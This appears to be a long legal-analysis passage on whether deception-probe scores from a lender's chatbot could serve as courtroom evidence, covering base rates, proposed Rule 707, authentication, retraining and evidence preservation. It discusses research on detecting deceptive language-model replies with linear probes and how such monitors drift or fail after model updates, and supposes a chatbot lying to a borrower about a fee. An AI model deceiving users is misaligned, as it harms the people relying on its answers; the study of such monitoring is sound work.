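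A judge can admit part of an expert's opinion and exclude the rest. In *United States v. Glynn* (2008), Judge Rakoff let a firearms examiner tell the jury that a bullet had more likely than not come from a certain gun, but nothing stronger. The borrower's expert might similarly testify that the reply scored higher than 99% of a random sample of the chatbot's other replies, if that is what the data show. Testifying that the chatbot lied would go further, and a judge might well find the gap between the data and that conclusion too great. The experiment that suppresses the chatbot's representation of the fee would narrow the gap, but few litigants could afford it.

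### How often a flag is right

Suppose a probe flags 95% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones. The probability that a flagged reply is deceptive depends on how common deceptive replies are. If 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive, then 100,000 replies include 100 deceptive ones, of which the probe flags 95. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only 95 of the 1,094 flags, or about 8.7%, are correct.

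If 1 reply in 10 is deceptive, the same probe flags 9,500 deceptive replies and 900 honest ones, and about 91% of its flags are right. In general, where *s* is the share of deceptive replies the probe catches, *f* is the share of honest replies it wrongly flags, and *b* is the share of all replies that are deceptive (the base rate),

share of flags that are right = sb ÷ (sb + f(1 − b))

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported error rates like these in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which tested a probe on Llama-3.3-70B in situations such as concealing insider trading. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. They still judged such probes inadequate as a robust defence against deception. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* did much worse at similar false-alarm rates, although its AUROC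 was nearly perfect.

| Probe | Deceptive cases caught | False alarms | Flags that are right if 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive | If 1 in 100 | If 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, lowest result | 95% | 1% | 8.7% | 49% | 91% |
| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 2.8% | 22% | 76% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 1.9% | 16% | 68% |

The last three columns are calculated from the published rates, and the *AgentDecept* rows are only rough estimates. Tightening the threshold made that probe's flags slightly less reliable, because it cut false alarms by half but detections by two-thirds.

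If 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of deceptive replies would have to flag fewer than 1 honest reply in 1,000 for half its flags to be right. To show with 95% confidence that the probe meets this standard, a developer would have to test it on about 3,000 honest replies without a single false alarm. The developer could easily collect that many replies, but somebody would have to confirm that they were honest.

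No one knows the base rate for the lender's chatbot. The borrower would say that 1 in 1,000 is the wrong figure anyway, because the reply she received isn't a random one. The lender charged the fee, so the reply was false. The relevant base rate is the share of the chatbot's false replies that are lies rather than honest mistakes. That share could be 1 in 10 even if only 1 in 1,000 of all replies is deceptive.

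The higher base rate helps her, but it also changes which false-alarm rate she needs. The 1% rate was measured on ordinary chat. Honest mistakes about a fee may produce activations much more like those of a lie than ordinary chat does. If the probe flagged 20% of honest mistakes, a flag would be right only about 35% of the time, even if 1 in 10 false replies were a lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* warned that many tests of deception detectors don't separate lies from mistakes, so her expert may have to measure the rate she needs.

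These percentages describe flags in general, but the weight of her 0.97 score depends on how much more often deceptive replies score near 0.97 than honest ones do. Suppose that 6% of known deceptive replies and 0.4% of honest ones score between 0.96 and 0.98. A score in that range is then 15 times as common among deceptive replies. The probability that hers was a lie is about 1.5% if 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and about 63% if 1 in 10 is. The score is 0.97 in both cases, so it can't be the probability that the chatbot lied.

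In that invented example, a score of 0.97 is weaker evidence than a typical flag, because most lies score above 0.98. If the developer had set its threshold at 0.99 to reduce false alarms, the log would contain the 0.97 score but no flag, which would also weaken the borrower's argument that the company had a warning.

A careful expert would give the jury the likelihood ratio of 15, not a probability of lying. TrueAllele reports DNA matches the same way, and the jury weighs the other evidence. That evidence might include internal emails about fee complaints, or show that the chatbot's instructions included the correct loan terms, and either would change the odds far more than the probe does.

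Suing on behalf of 5,000 customers would help less than it might seem to. If the probe flagged most replies about early repayment and hardly any others, that pattern would need explaining, but 5,000 nearly identical replies are not 5,000 independent tests. If the probe mistakes "there is no early-repayment fee" for a lie because the statement is negative, it will probably do so every time.

### Proposed Rule 707

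All this assumes that an expert testifies. A lender that wanted to blame the developer might instead call a customer-service manager to read the score off a screen. Rule 702 covers expert testimony, and it is unclear whether it applies to a machine's conclusion when no expert presents it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has spent about three years on this gap. It drafted a new rule because it didn't want to amend Rule 702 again so soon after the 2023 amendment, or to add a specialised passage on machines to a general rule.

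The draft that the committee published in August 2025 would require "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements, if the evidence would fall under that rule had a witness testified to it. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments". National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives thermometers and scales as examples. The article reports that the committee voted 8–1 to publish, with the Justice Department against.

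The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it, according to Furman. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence, and other critics worried that parties would see it as permission to proceed without an expert.

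At its meeting on 7 May 2026 the committee considered three new versions. One required an expert to establish reliability, and a stricter one also required an expert at trial. Members preferred the third, which "ordinarily" requires the party offering the evidence to provide an expert but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. The redraft replaces "machine-generated" evidence with the products of "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It does not cover facts that a court can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps. Andrea Roth, the law professor who compares machines with witnesses, told the committee she assumed an expert could meet the requirement by affidavit.

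The two texts would treat the borrower's three kinds of readout differently from one another, though not very differently from each other's results:

| Offered without an expert | August 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation log | Probably not covered: a machine generated it, but a witness reading out the numbers would give no opinion | Probably not covered, for the same reason, although a language model is artificial intelligence |
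| Score in a column headed "deception" | Covered, unless a judge accepted that a probe is a simple scientific instrument | Covered if the probe is artificial intelligence, which it almost certainly is |
| Decoder's sentence about the chatbot's reasoning | Covered | Covered |

These classifications are inferences from the drafts, since neither mentions interpretability. The raw log hardly matters, because nobody could use it at trial without an expert. The probe is one line of arithmetic, but the quality of its score depends much more on the numbers in that line, which came from training on somebody's labelled examples. For that reason it isn't comparable to a thermometer, though a party might have argued that it was under the 2025 text.

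The redraft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people set. A probe predicts whether a reply is deceptive. Companies build monitors so that somebody can act on them, though a lawyer might argue that a monitor that only writes to a log influences nothing. If the borrower offers the score only to show that the developer had a warning, neither text should apply, because no expert opinion would be involved.

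The note that accompanies the redraft suggests that a judge consider factors such as whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether outsiders can evaluate it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output. An expert may overcome that by explaining how the developer trained the system and showing that studies found a low error rate. This exception suits a probe reasonably well, since an expert can describe its training completely even if she can't explain each number. A decoder's output would be much harder to admit this way because decoders have no comparable error rate.

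The drafters seem to have had in mind a party that offers output from its own system, or at least one it chose. The borrower would instead be offering the developer's score against the developer, and would have to prove that the probe is reliable using training data, error rates and records that only the developer has. The developer could resist by pointing out how little she had proved, even though it built the monitor and runs it every day. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts that vendors will be reluctant to reveal such information at hearings under the rule. A judge could reduce the unfairness by ordering discovery on the probe first, or by treating a developer's own reliance on its monitor as some evidence that it works.

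### Whether existing rules are enough

The Justice Department opposes Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the May meeting that judges can already require experts and other information under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. She said courts had not yet seen the problem of parties offering AI output without an expert, and she worried about tools that combine AI with other software. In a 13-page letter, the department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

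Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished software that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers relationships. Roth agreed, and added that under current law a judge could admit the tool's conclusions through a lay witness without applying Rule 702. She called that untenable. The same distinction applies to a readout, where a log of activations is like the copied phone and the label "deception" is like an inferred relationship.

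The two sides also disagree about the facts. A witness at a January hearing had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be right, because the witness searched only for generative AI, and a search of case law would miss evidence that a defence lawyer didn't challenge or a judge admitted without a written opinion.

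The department is right that the problem with readouts lies in the future, and existing rules would cover most of it. A party who wants a jury to believe that a chatbot lied will nearly always need an expert, so Rule 702 would apply. The difficult case is a bare score that a lay witness reads aloud. Rule 701 already forbids lay witnesses to give opinions that rest on specialised knowledge, but a manager who reads a number from a screen may not seem to be giving an opinion. The opposing lawyer would have to persuade the judge that the heading above the number is itself an opinion.

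The committee recommended no action in May and sent the redraft to expert panels, which met in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists had trouble separating "AI-generated" conclusions from "ordinary uses of software". The distinction is hard to draw for probes, which can use logistic regression, a method banks have long used to score loan applicants. A definition wide enough to include a deception probe would probably also include a bank's credit model.

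In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of the rule more than three years from taking effect. By 3 November, Overley (2026) reported, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Until a new rule takes effect, judges will have to decide whether to admit a deception score under the existing Rules 403, 701 and 702.

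## When the model has been updated, retrained or deleted

An expert can measure a probe's mistakes on the borrower's chatbot only if she has the version that wrote the reply, but the developer retrained the chatbot two weeks later. If the developer archived the old weights, the borrower still has to show that the archived file is the right one. If it didn't, the expert may have only a later version to test, and a judge would have good reason to distrust the results as evidence about the earlier one.

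### What has to match

To reproduce a readout, an expert needs the chatbot's whole input as well as the model's weights, and the borrower never saw most of that input. A lender normally gives its chatbot standing instructions, called a system prompt, and the software may look up documents for each question, such as a fee schedule, and add them to the input. Suppose the software failed to fetch the schedule for the original reply, but the expert includes it in her rerun. The rerun would then show the activations of a model that had been given the correct terms, which could make an innocent mistake look like a lie.

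The formatting matters too, because developers insert special markers to show a model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst left these markers out and found that the models mostly stopped describing themselves as they had been trained to. This had a bigger effect than any of her rewordings of the question. An expert who pastes the borrower's conversation into the old model as plain text might therefore be studying something quite unlike the chatbot.

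The lender's product name may not identify the weights. A developer can run two versions at once to compare them, or serve some customers a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. A developer that retrains a chatbot will often retrain its probe too, and running the old chatbot with the new probe would produce a score that the monitor never computed.

The lender probably holds the system prompt and the fee schedule, while the developer holds the weights, the probe and the record of how its servers ran them. If something is missing, the expert can try the likely alternatives. If the probe's score is high both with and without the fee schedule, the result doesn't depend on whether the chatbot had the schedule. If the score is high only with the schedule, the borrower has to prove that the chatbot had it.

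An expert can check whether a model's weights have changed by comparing cryptographic hashes of the file that stores them. A hash function such as SHA-256 calculates a string of 64 characters from every byte of the file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one weight among billions gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible strings, so nobody expects two different files to share one. If the developer recorded the hash of the file in use on the day of the reply, and the file it produces two years later has the same hash, the weights are the same.

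A hash computed after the borrower sued would show only that the model file hadn't changed since then. To connect the file to her conversation, she also needs a deployment record showing which snapshot was answering customers at the time, ideally one that the developer's software created automatically then. A hash mismatch can have a harmless explanation, since saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash. An expert can check for this by comparing the weights themselves.

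### Why a rerun can differ

Even if everything matches, a rerun may not reproduce the original numbers exactly. Computers round at every step, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The chips that run language models add in whatever order is quickest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models give varying answers even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely word. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab traced this mainly to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The wording of the chatbot's reply to the borrower may therefore have depended partly on how busy the chatbot was.

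In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always choosing the most likely next word. In one case, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was more likely by a hundredth of a percentage point. The two runs then had different texts to continue, so the rest of their outputs could differ greatly. On a set of competition maths problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. When the researchers did the arithmetic with 32 bits per number instead of 16, that variation disappeared.

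The borrower's expert can avoid most of this problem by feeding the chatbot the recorded conversation, including its original reply, and reading the activations as it processes that text, instead of asking it to answer again. Rounding will still alter the activations slightly, but the text can't change. The probe's total for this reply was about 3.5. If rounding moved it by 0.05, the score would be 0.969 or 0.971, which matters only if the developer set its threshold for a flag at 0.97.

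To find out how often the old chatbot would have denied the fee, she should ask it the question several hundred times and report the proportion of denials. Engineers can also force reruns to match exactly. Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of one open model, although the method slowed the model considerably. Moving to another kind of chip can still change the results, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), which proposes a faster way to prevent this. A careful expert would record the chip and the software along with the score.

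### Authenticating the log and the weights

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item must authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. This is a low standard. An engineer could authenticate the log entry by testifying that she maintains the monitor and recognises the record. The developer could hardly dispute the log's authenticity, because it produced the log from its own files.

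Rule 902 lets a party avoid calling a witness for some electronic evidence if it gives the other side written notice and a chance to inspect the material. Rule 902(13) covers a record generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result, if a qualified person certifies this in writing. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification, usually a hash comparison, confirms the copy. Rule 902(14) suits a copy of the weights well, but the certificate would prove only that the copy matches the developer's file. Someone would still have to show that this file was running when the borrower asked her question.

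The probe score is more awkward because Rule 902(13) and Rule 901(b)(9) both refer to an "accurate result". Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate evidence by describing the system that produced it. The developer's software may have accurately recorded that the probe computed 0.97 even if the probe detects deception poorly. Authentication ought to concern only the record. Whether the probe detects deception is a question of reliability, which judges decide under the stricter standard of Rule 702.

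Judges don't always separate authenticity from reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, found 19 federal opinions issued between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule. Several required proof that a system was reliable before accepting that the evidence was genuine. For example, a Mississippi federal court held that certificates for data from a UPS truck were inadequate because they didn't address the accuracy of the process or system. A New York federal court refused to admit in advance a set of spreadsheets of encrypted messages, partly because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. The New York case was the only one of the 19 in which a party might have used AI to create the evidence, because software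 had allegedly used AI to decrypt and organise the messages.

If the judge followed that reasoning, the lender could argue that the borrower hadn't authenticated the score until she proved that the probe works. She should answer that she is authenticating a log entry. She could also take the easier route of calling a witness with knowledge, which 13 of the 19 opinions mentioned, while in only two did the party offering the evidence rely on Rule 901(b)(9). In the study's Eighth Circuit case, a woman had used an Apple AirTag to trace missing mail, and her testimony was enough although she was "not familiar with the internal operations of the device". An engineer who built the monitor would be a much better witness.

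An expert would also have to authenticate her new score by testifying that she used this snapshot, probe and conversation. The matching hashes would support her testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules intends reliability standards to replace Rule 901(b)(9) wherever its proposed rule on AI evidence applies, if that rule is ever adopted. The essay recommends keeping Rule 901(b)(9) for now, because the proposal wouldn't cover other computer-generated evidence, which might escape any check on its accuracy.

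### An old probe on a new model

Suppose the developer overwrote the old weights, and the borrower's expert runs her conversation through the current chatbot and gets 0.40 from the old probe. The developer says this proves the original alarm was false. Whether it proves anything depends on how well a probe trained on one version of a model works on the next.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in 12 ways and measured the change in AUC. Quantization reduced a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, the proportion was between 43% and 54%, and about one probe in seven was no longer usable.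 The frequency of such drops also depended on what the probe detected, from 57% of cases for private information to 8% for requests that a model should refuse.

A smaller experiment in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Probes on a small Qwen model lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC, on a 100-point scale, after fine-tuning taught the model to refuse harmful requests, but quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

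Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reported a more encouraging result. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, not yet trained as assistants, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat version and a version trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction inside the model that separates safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test. A probe can still work after a rotation if enough of the difference between safe and unsafe requests remains along the probe's own direction.

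Much of the disagreement between Duan and Tsatsos probably comes from their different tests. Duan measured each probe at six fixed depths in the model, including depths where it may have been fragile, whereas Tsatsos chose the depth that worked best on training data. Tsatsos also tested only probes for harmful requests. Neither tested a deception probe, so the borrower's expert would have to measure how well her probe carries over.

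A probe that still ranks cases correctly can also give misleading scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests, then switched to an updated model without changing the threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless requests flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC, which measures ranking, never moved by more than 0.0058 in any comparison. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but many harmless requests can cross a fixed threshold. Updates more than doubled the false-alarm rate in ten of the 18 comparisons and at least halved it in one.

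A change that large would make a probe on the borrower's chatbot much less reliable. If one reply in a hundred is deceptive, a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate might be right about half the time when it flags a reply. If the false-alarm rate rose to 15%, only about 6% of its flags would be right, even if it now caught every deceptive reply. A number from the old probe on the new model therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.97 in the log.

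The expert could recalibrate the probe. Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless requests, and the false-alarm rate returned to its target in all nine comparisons where they report the result. Duan trained new probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, which suggests that the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. But while a recalibrated probe can measure the new chatbot properly, it can't show what the old chatbot's activations were when it wrote to the borrower.

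Sparse autoencoders and decoders also carry over unevenly from one version of a model to another. Tsatsos describes work by Connor Kissane and colleagues, who applied an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version. It preserved 98.85% of the model's ability to predict the next word, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat version. The same approach worked poorly on an early Gemma model. Another group found that components from a base model remained relevant in the chat version but became active in different patterns. An expert who finds a "hidden charges" component in both versions might therefore be wrong to assume that it responds to the same passages.

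The layer being read matters too. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested autoencoders on a diffusion language model, which produces text by filling in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. At every layer tested except the deepest, an autoencoder from the base version worked almost as well in the instruction-trained version as a new one. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on maths problems and found that only a small subset of components changed much. That may reassure a developer whose update had nothing to do with loans, but it helps less if the developer retrained the chatbot specifically to mention fees, since the components that changed would probably be the ones in dispute.

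*Activation Oracles* describes oracles that were trained only on a starting model and then used to audit fine-tuned versions with no further training. This is useful for finding out what fine-tuning has put into a model. In court, it raises a further doubt about each answer, because the expert would have to show that the oracle still reads the altered activations correctly.

Training can change a model's readouts without changing its behaviour, so the old and new chatbots could answer a question identically but give different readouts. If the developer replaced the underlying model altogether, the old probe might not fit, because the new model's lists of activations could be a different length.

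### A comparison with hypnosis

Courts have faced a similar problem with human witnesses. In the 1970s and 1980s, police and defence lawyers sometimes had witnesses hypnotised to help them remember. Judges worried that hypnosis could change the memories it was meant to recover.

The leading US case is *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987). Vickie Rock shot her husband during a quarrel and couldn't remember exactly how. After two sessions of hypnosis, she recalled that her finger had not been on the trigger and that the gun had gone off when he grabbed her arm. An expert found that the gun was defective and could fire without anyone pulling the trigger. Arkansas barred witnesses from testifying about anything they remembered only after hypnosis, so the judge limited her to what she had told the hypnotist beforehand. The jury convicted her of manslaughter.

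The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in her favour by five votes to four, holding that a state can't apply such a blanket ban to a defendant who wants to testify in her own defence. But it accepted that a hypnotised person is suggestible and may invent details to fill gaps. She may also become as sure of her false memories as of her true ones, which makes cross-examination less effective. The court left open how states should treat other witnesses. Many states exclude what a witness remembers only after hypnosis, while some admit it with safeguards, such as a recording of what the witness said beforehand.

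Retraining a model on the subject in dispute resembles hypnotising a witness. Suppose the developer gave its chatbot thousands of examples in which the assistant correctly tells customers about early-repayment fees. An expert who then examined the chatbot's activations on the borrower's question might find a strong representation of the fee. That would show what the developer had taught the chatbot after the event, but perhaps not what the chatbot represented when it wrote to her. The error could also favour the developer. The retrained chatbot might produce a low deception score on the old conversation because it now represents "there is no early-repayment fee" as someone else's mistake.

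Many courts let a hypnotised witness repeat what she demonstrably remembered before the session, which suggests a sensible way to treat the log. The monitor's entry of 0.97 was likewise recorded before the retraining, so the retraining doesn't affect it. An expert's later reading of the retrained chatbot should be admitted, if at all, only as evidence about the retrained chatbot, unless the expert can show that updates of that kind leave the readout almost unchanged. She might show this by comparing other snapshots from before and after similar updates, if the developer kept them.

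Retrained models differ from hypnotised witnesses in two ways. First, a developer can cheaply store a copy of a model before retraining it, which nobody can do with a witness before her hypnosis. A court can reasonably be stricter about retrained models, because the party that did the retraining could have avoided the problem. Second, *Rock* depended on a defendant's right to tell her own story, and neither the borrower nor the developer has a comparable right to present a chatbot's activations. An executive on trial for fraud might claim one if the only surviving readout favoured him. *Scheffer*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the military's ban on polygraph evidence, would be a serious obstacle, since the Court distinguished *Rock* because the ban hadn't stopped the airman from giving his own version of the facts at trial.

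### When the developer has to stop deleting

A company may normally delete its own data. In US federal courts, its duty to preserve evidence begins when it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files one. From then on it has to suspend any routine deletion that would destroy relevant material. A letter from the borrower's lawyer would plainly trigger the duty, but a single log entry among what may be hundreds of flags a day almost certainly wouldn't.

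The developer retrained the chatbot two weeks after the reply, apparently before the borrower had paid off the loan or complained to anyone. If it deleted the old weights that day, it probably broke no duty. That would change if other customers had already threatened to sue over the same false answer, or if the developer had kept the old snapshot for a year and deleted it after receiving her complaint.

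If a developer's lawyers order extra probes and it later claims that the results are work product, it is claiming that it prepared them because it already expected litigation. Some US judges have reasoned that a company that expected a lawsuit for the purpose of work-product protection must also have expected one for the purpose of its duty to preserve evidence. The developer would then have trouble explaining why it deleted a snapshot of the model a week after the probes.

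The duty to preserve evidence falls on parties and likely parties to a lawsuit. If the borrower threatens to sue only the lender, the developer may have no duty to keep anything until she serves it with a subpoena. At the first sign of a dispute, she should write to both companies and ask them to keep the model snapshot that answered her, the probe and its threshold, the system prompt, any documents the software fetched, and the deployment records.

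Keeping a snapshot is not very burdensome. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, about the same as the activations from 1,400 exchanges as long as hers. *Who Put the I in AI?* notes that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of the models it deprecates. That promise doesn't obviously cover every small update or the probes that ran beside the models. The developer could fairly object that each extra copy could be stolen and that old weights are useless without the software to run them, but these are reasons to store one copy carefully.

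### Rule 37(e)

Federal judges deal with lost electronic evidence under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule applies only if a party should have preserved the information for a current or expected lawsuit, the party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and further discovery can't restore or replace it.

The last condition applies differently to activations and weights. If the developer has deleted the borrower's activations but the weights and the conversation survive, an expert can recompute the activations, so a judge could find that they are not lost. Weights are much harder to replace. Retraining the model on the same data would normally produce different weights because of rounding and random choices during training.

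Some updates are reversible, though. Developers often fine-tune a model by adding a small set of numbers, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. If the developer merged the adapter into the weights but kept a copy of the adapter, an engineer could subtract it and recover the old weights, apart from rounding errors. The borrower should ask how the developer retrained the chatbot before concluding that the old version is gone.

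If the evidence is lost for good and the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. For the borrower, that might mean letting the jury hear about the deletion, or barring the developer from arguing that the chatbot's internals would have shown an innocent mistake. For harsher sanctions, the judge must find that the developer intended to deprive her of the evidence. Even gross negligence isn't enough, but the judge needn't make a separate finding of harm. The judge may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against the developer. Some state courts are less demanding, and new EU product-liability rules let a court presume that a product was defective when a company fails to disclose evidence.

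The borrower would have difficulty proving intent from a deletion that every retraining triggers automatically. Her case would be stronger if the developer archived every other version and deleted only hers, or if an engineer's message linked the deletion to her complaint. If she proved intent, a presumption might help her more than the snapshot would have, because it would let the jury conclude that the chatbot lied, whereas an expert with the snapshot could say that the reply scored higher than most honest ones. The judge could limit this advantage by presuming only that the tests would have confirmed the monitor's score.

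A borrower who fears the model will be deleted can ask a court for early discovery. Discovery normally begins only after the parties have met to plan it, but a judge can order it sooner. Apple obtained such an order in October 2026 in its lawsuit accusing OpenAI and former Apple employees of misusing trade secrets. Schliep (2026), in *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*, reported that the judge called Apple's concerns about preserving some of the evidence "well-taken".

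According to *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026), an Italian news report, Judge Edward Davila saw a concrete danger that evidence might be destroyed. He ordered the defendants to hand over forensic images they had already made of devices, and the history of one chat from 1 January 2026 onwards. He refused early access to research documents on subjects such as batteries, and told Apple to narrow a request whose central term he found amorphous. Nobody asked for a model's weights, but the ruling is useful to the borrower because a request for the snapshot that answered her at a stated time is much more like a request for the chat history than one for OpenAI's research files.

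### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The most far-reaching preservation order against an AI company concerned text. In May 2025, in the New York copyright litigation, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output log data that it would otherwise delete, until further notice. This included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The news organisations had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round newspaper paywalls might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

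OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy promises to millions of people unconnected to the case. Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. The order didn't cover business customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, or customers whose contracts provided that OpenAI would store nothing. The parties later agreed to end the general duty to save new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI kept what it had already saved and continued to preserve data from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified. The later order to hand over 20 million conversations was separate.

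Neither Wang nor Stein addressed activations or monitor scores. Cen and colleagues list model versions and "intermediate artifacts" among the material whose retention the parties to that litigation have disputed, so those questions may still come up. The order shows that a judge can override a company's deletion schedule, even if that somewhat reduces other people's privacy. An order to keep one snapshot would be more modest, since it wouldn't require the developer to store any more customers' messages.

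An order to start recording activations would go further, because the developer currently keeps them for only a fraction of a second. *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), in which film studios sued the operators of a file-sharing website, is a loose precedent. A federal magistrate judge in California held that data passing briefly through the memory of the site's servers was electronically stored information. She ordered the operators to begin saving it but didn't punish them for failing to do so earlier. A judge who followed that case could order the developer to log activations. The developer would have a good argument that if it kept the weights and conversations, an expert could recompute the same information later, without the need to store about 100 terabytes for every million exchanges.

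### Retraining as a repair

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence often prevents the borrower from telling the jury that the developer retrained the chatbot two weeks after its false reply, even though the retraining looks like an admission that something was wrong. If a party takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely, its opponent can't use the measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule exists partly because people might hesitate to fix dangerous things if the repair counted against them.

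If the developer retrained the chatbot to mention fees, the update looks like a repair under Rule 407. However, the committee that amended the rule in 1997 explained that it covers only changes made after the event that caused the damage. The developer retrained the chatbot after the false reply but before the borrower paid off her loan and the lender charged her. If the harmful event was the reply, Rule 407 applies. If it was the early repayment, she can tell the jury about the retraining, and can add that the developer corrected the chatbot but not what the chatbot had already told her. No court seems to have decided how the rule applies when a false statement causes harm weeks later.

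The rule also doesn't apply to evidence offered for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the developer denies it. If the developer claims that nobody could have stopped the chatbot making this mistake, she could prove that the developer did so in two weeks. If she sues only the lender, most federal courts would allow the evidence, because the lender didn't carry out the repair.

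Rule 407 also governs what a jury may hear, not what a party must disclose or preserve. The developer can't use it to withhold the retraining records or the old snapshot, and it has no bearing on a deletion. Several federal appeals courts have distinguished a repair from the investigation that led to it. If the developer tested the old chatbot after the complaint and found the deception probe firing on every question about fees, the test results might be admissible even though the retraining isn't. Its lawyers would then probably argue instead that the results are protected as work product.

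### Four versions of the same problem

A chatbot may also learn continually, its weights changing a little with every batch of conversations, so that no single snapshot would represent it for long. An expert who examined the model without switching off the learning could change it herself. The developer could save copies at intervals. If an expert ran the borrower's conversation through the copies saved just before and just after the reply and got similar scores, she could reasonably infer that the version that replied would have scored much the same. If the scores were 0.95 and 0.30, she could say very little about what that version would have scored.

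Some chatbots keep their weights fixed but save notes about each customer and load them at the start of the next conversation. These notes are part of the input, so an expert needs them as they were on the day of the conversation in question.

The table shows how a US civil court would probably treat each situation. Its entries are arguments by analogy, except for the ordinary rules on discovery and lost evidence.

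| State of the model | What a court could compel | What a readout would prove | The borrower's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen: the developer kept the exact snapshot | Inspection of the weights and probe on the developer's computers, with hashes and deployment records | How the model that wrote the reply processes it, apart from rounding | Her best case. Her expert can repeat the 0.97 and test it |
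| Updated: only a later version survives | The current model, records of the retraining, any adapter, and neighbouring snapshots | How a related model processes the conversation now, which is weak evidence about the earlier one | The log entry matters more than any new score |
| Continually learning: the weights keep changing | Saved copies and update records, and perhaps an order to save copies from now on | The state of the model when the developer saved each copy, with less value as the gap grows | Not her case, unless the chatbot kept learning between updates |
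| Deleted: no usable version survives | Logs, the probe if it survives, documents and testimony about the deletion | Nothing new about this reply, since only the monitor's original record remains | She relies on the 0.97 and, if the developer broke a duty, on Rule 37(e) |

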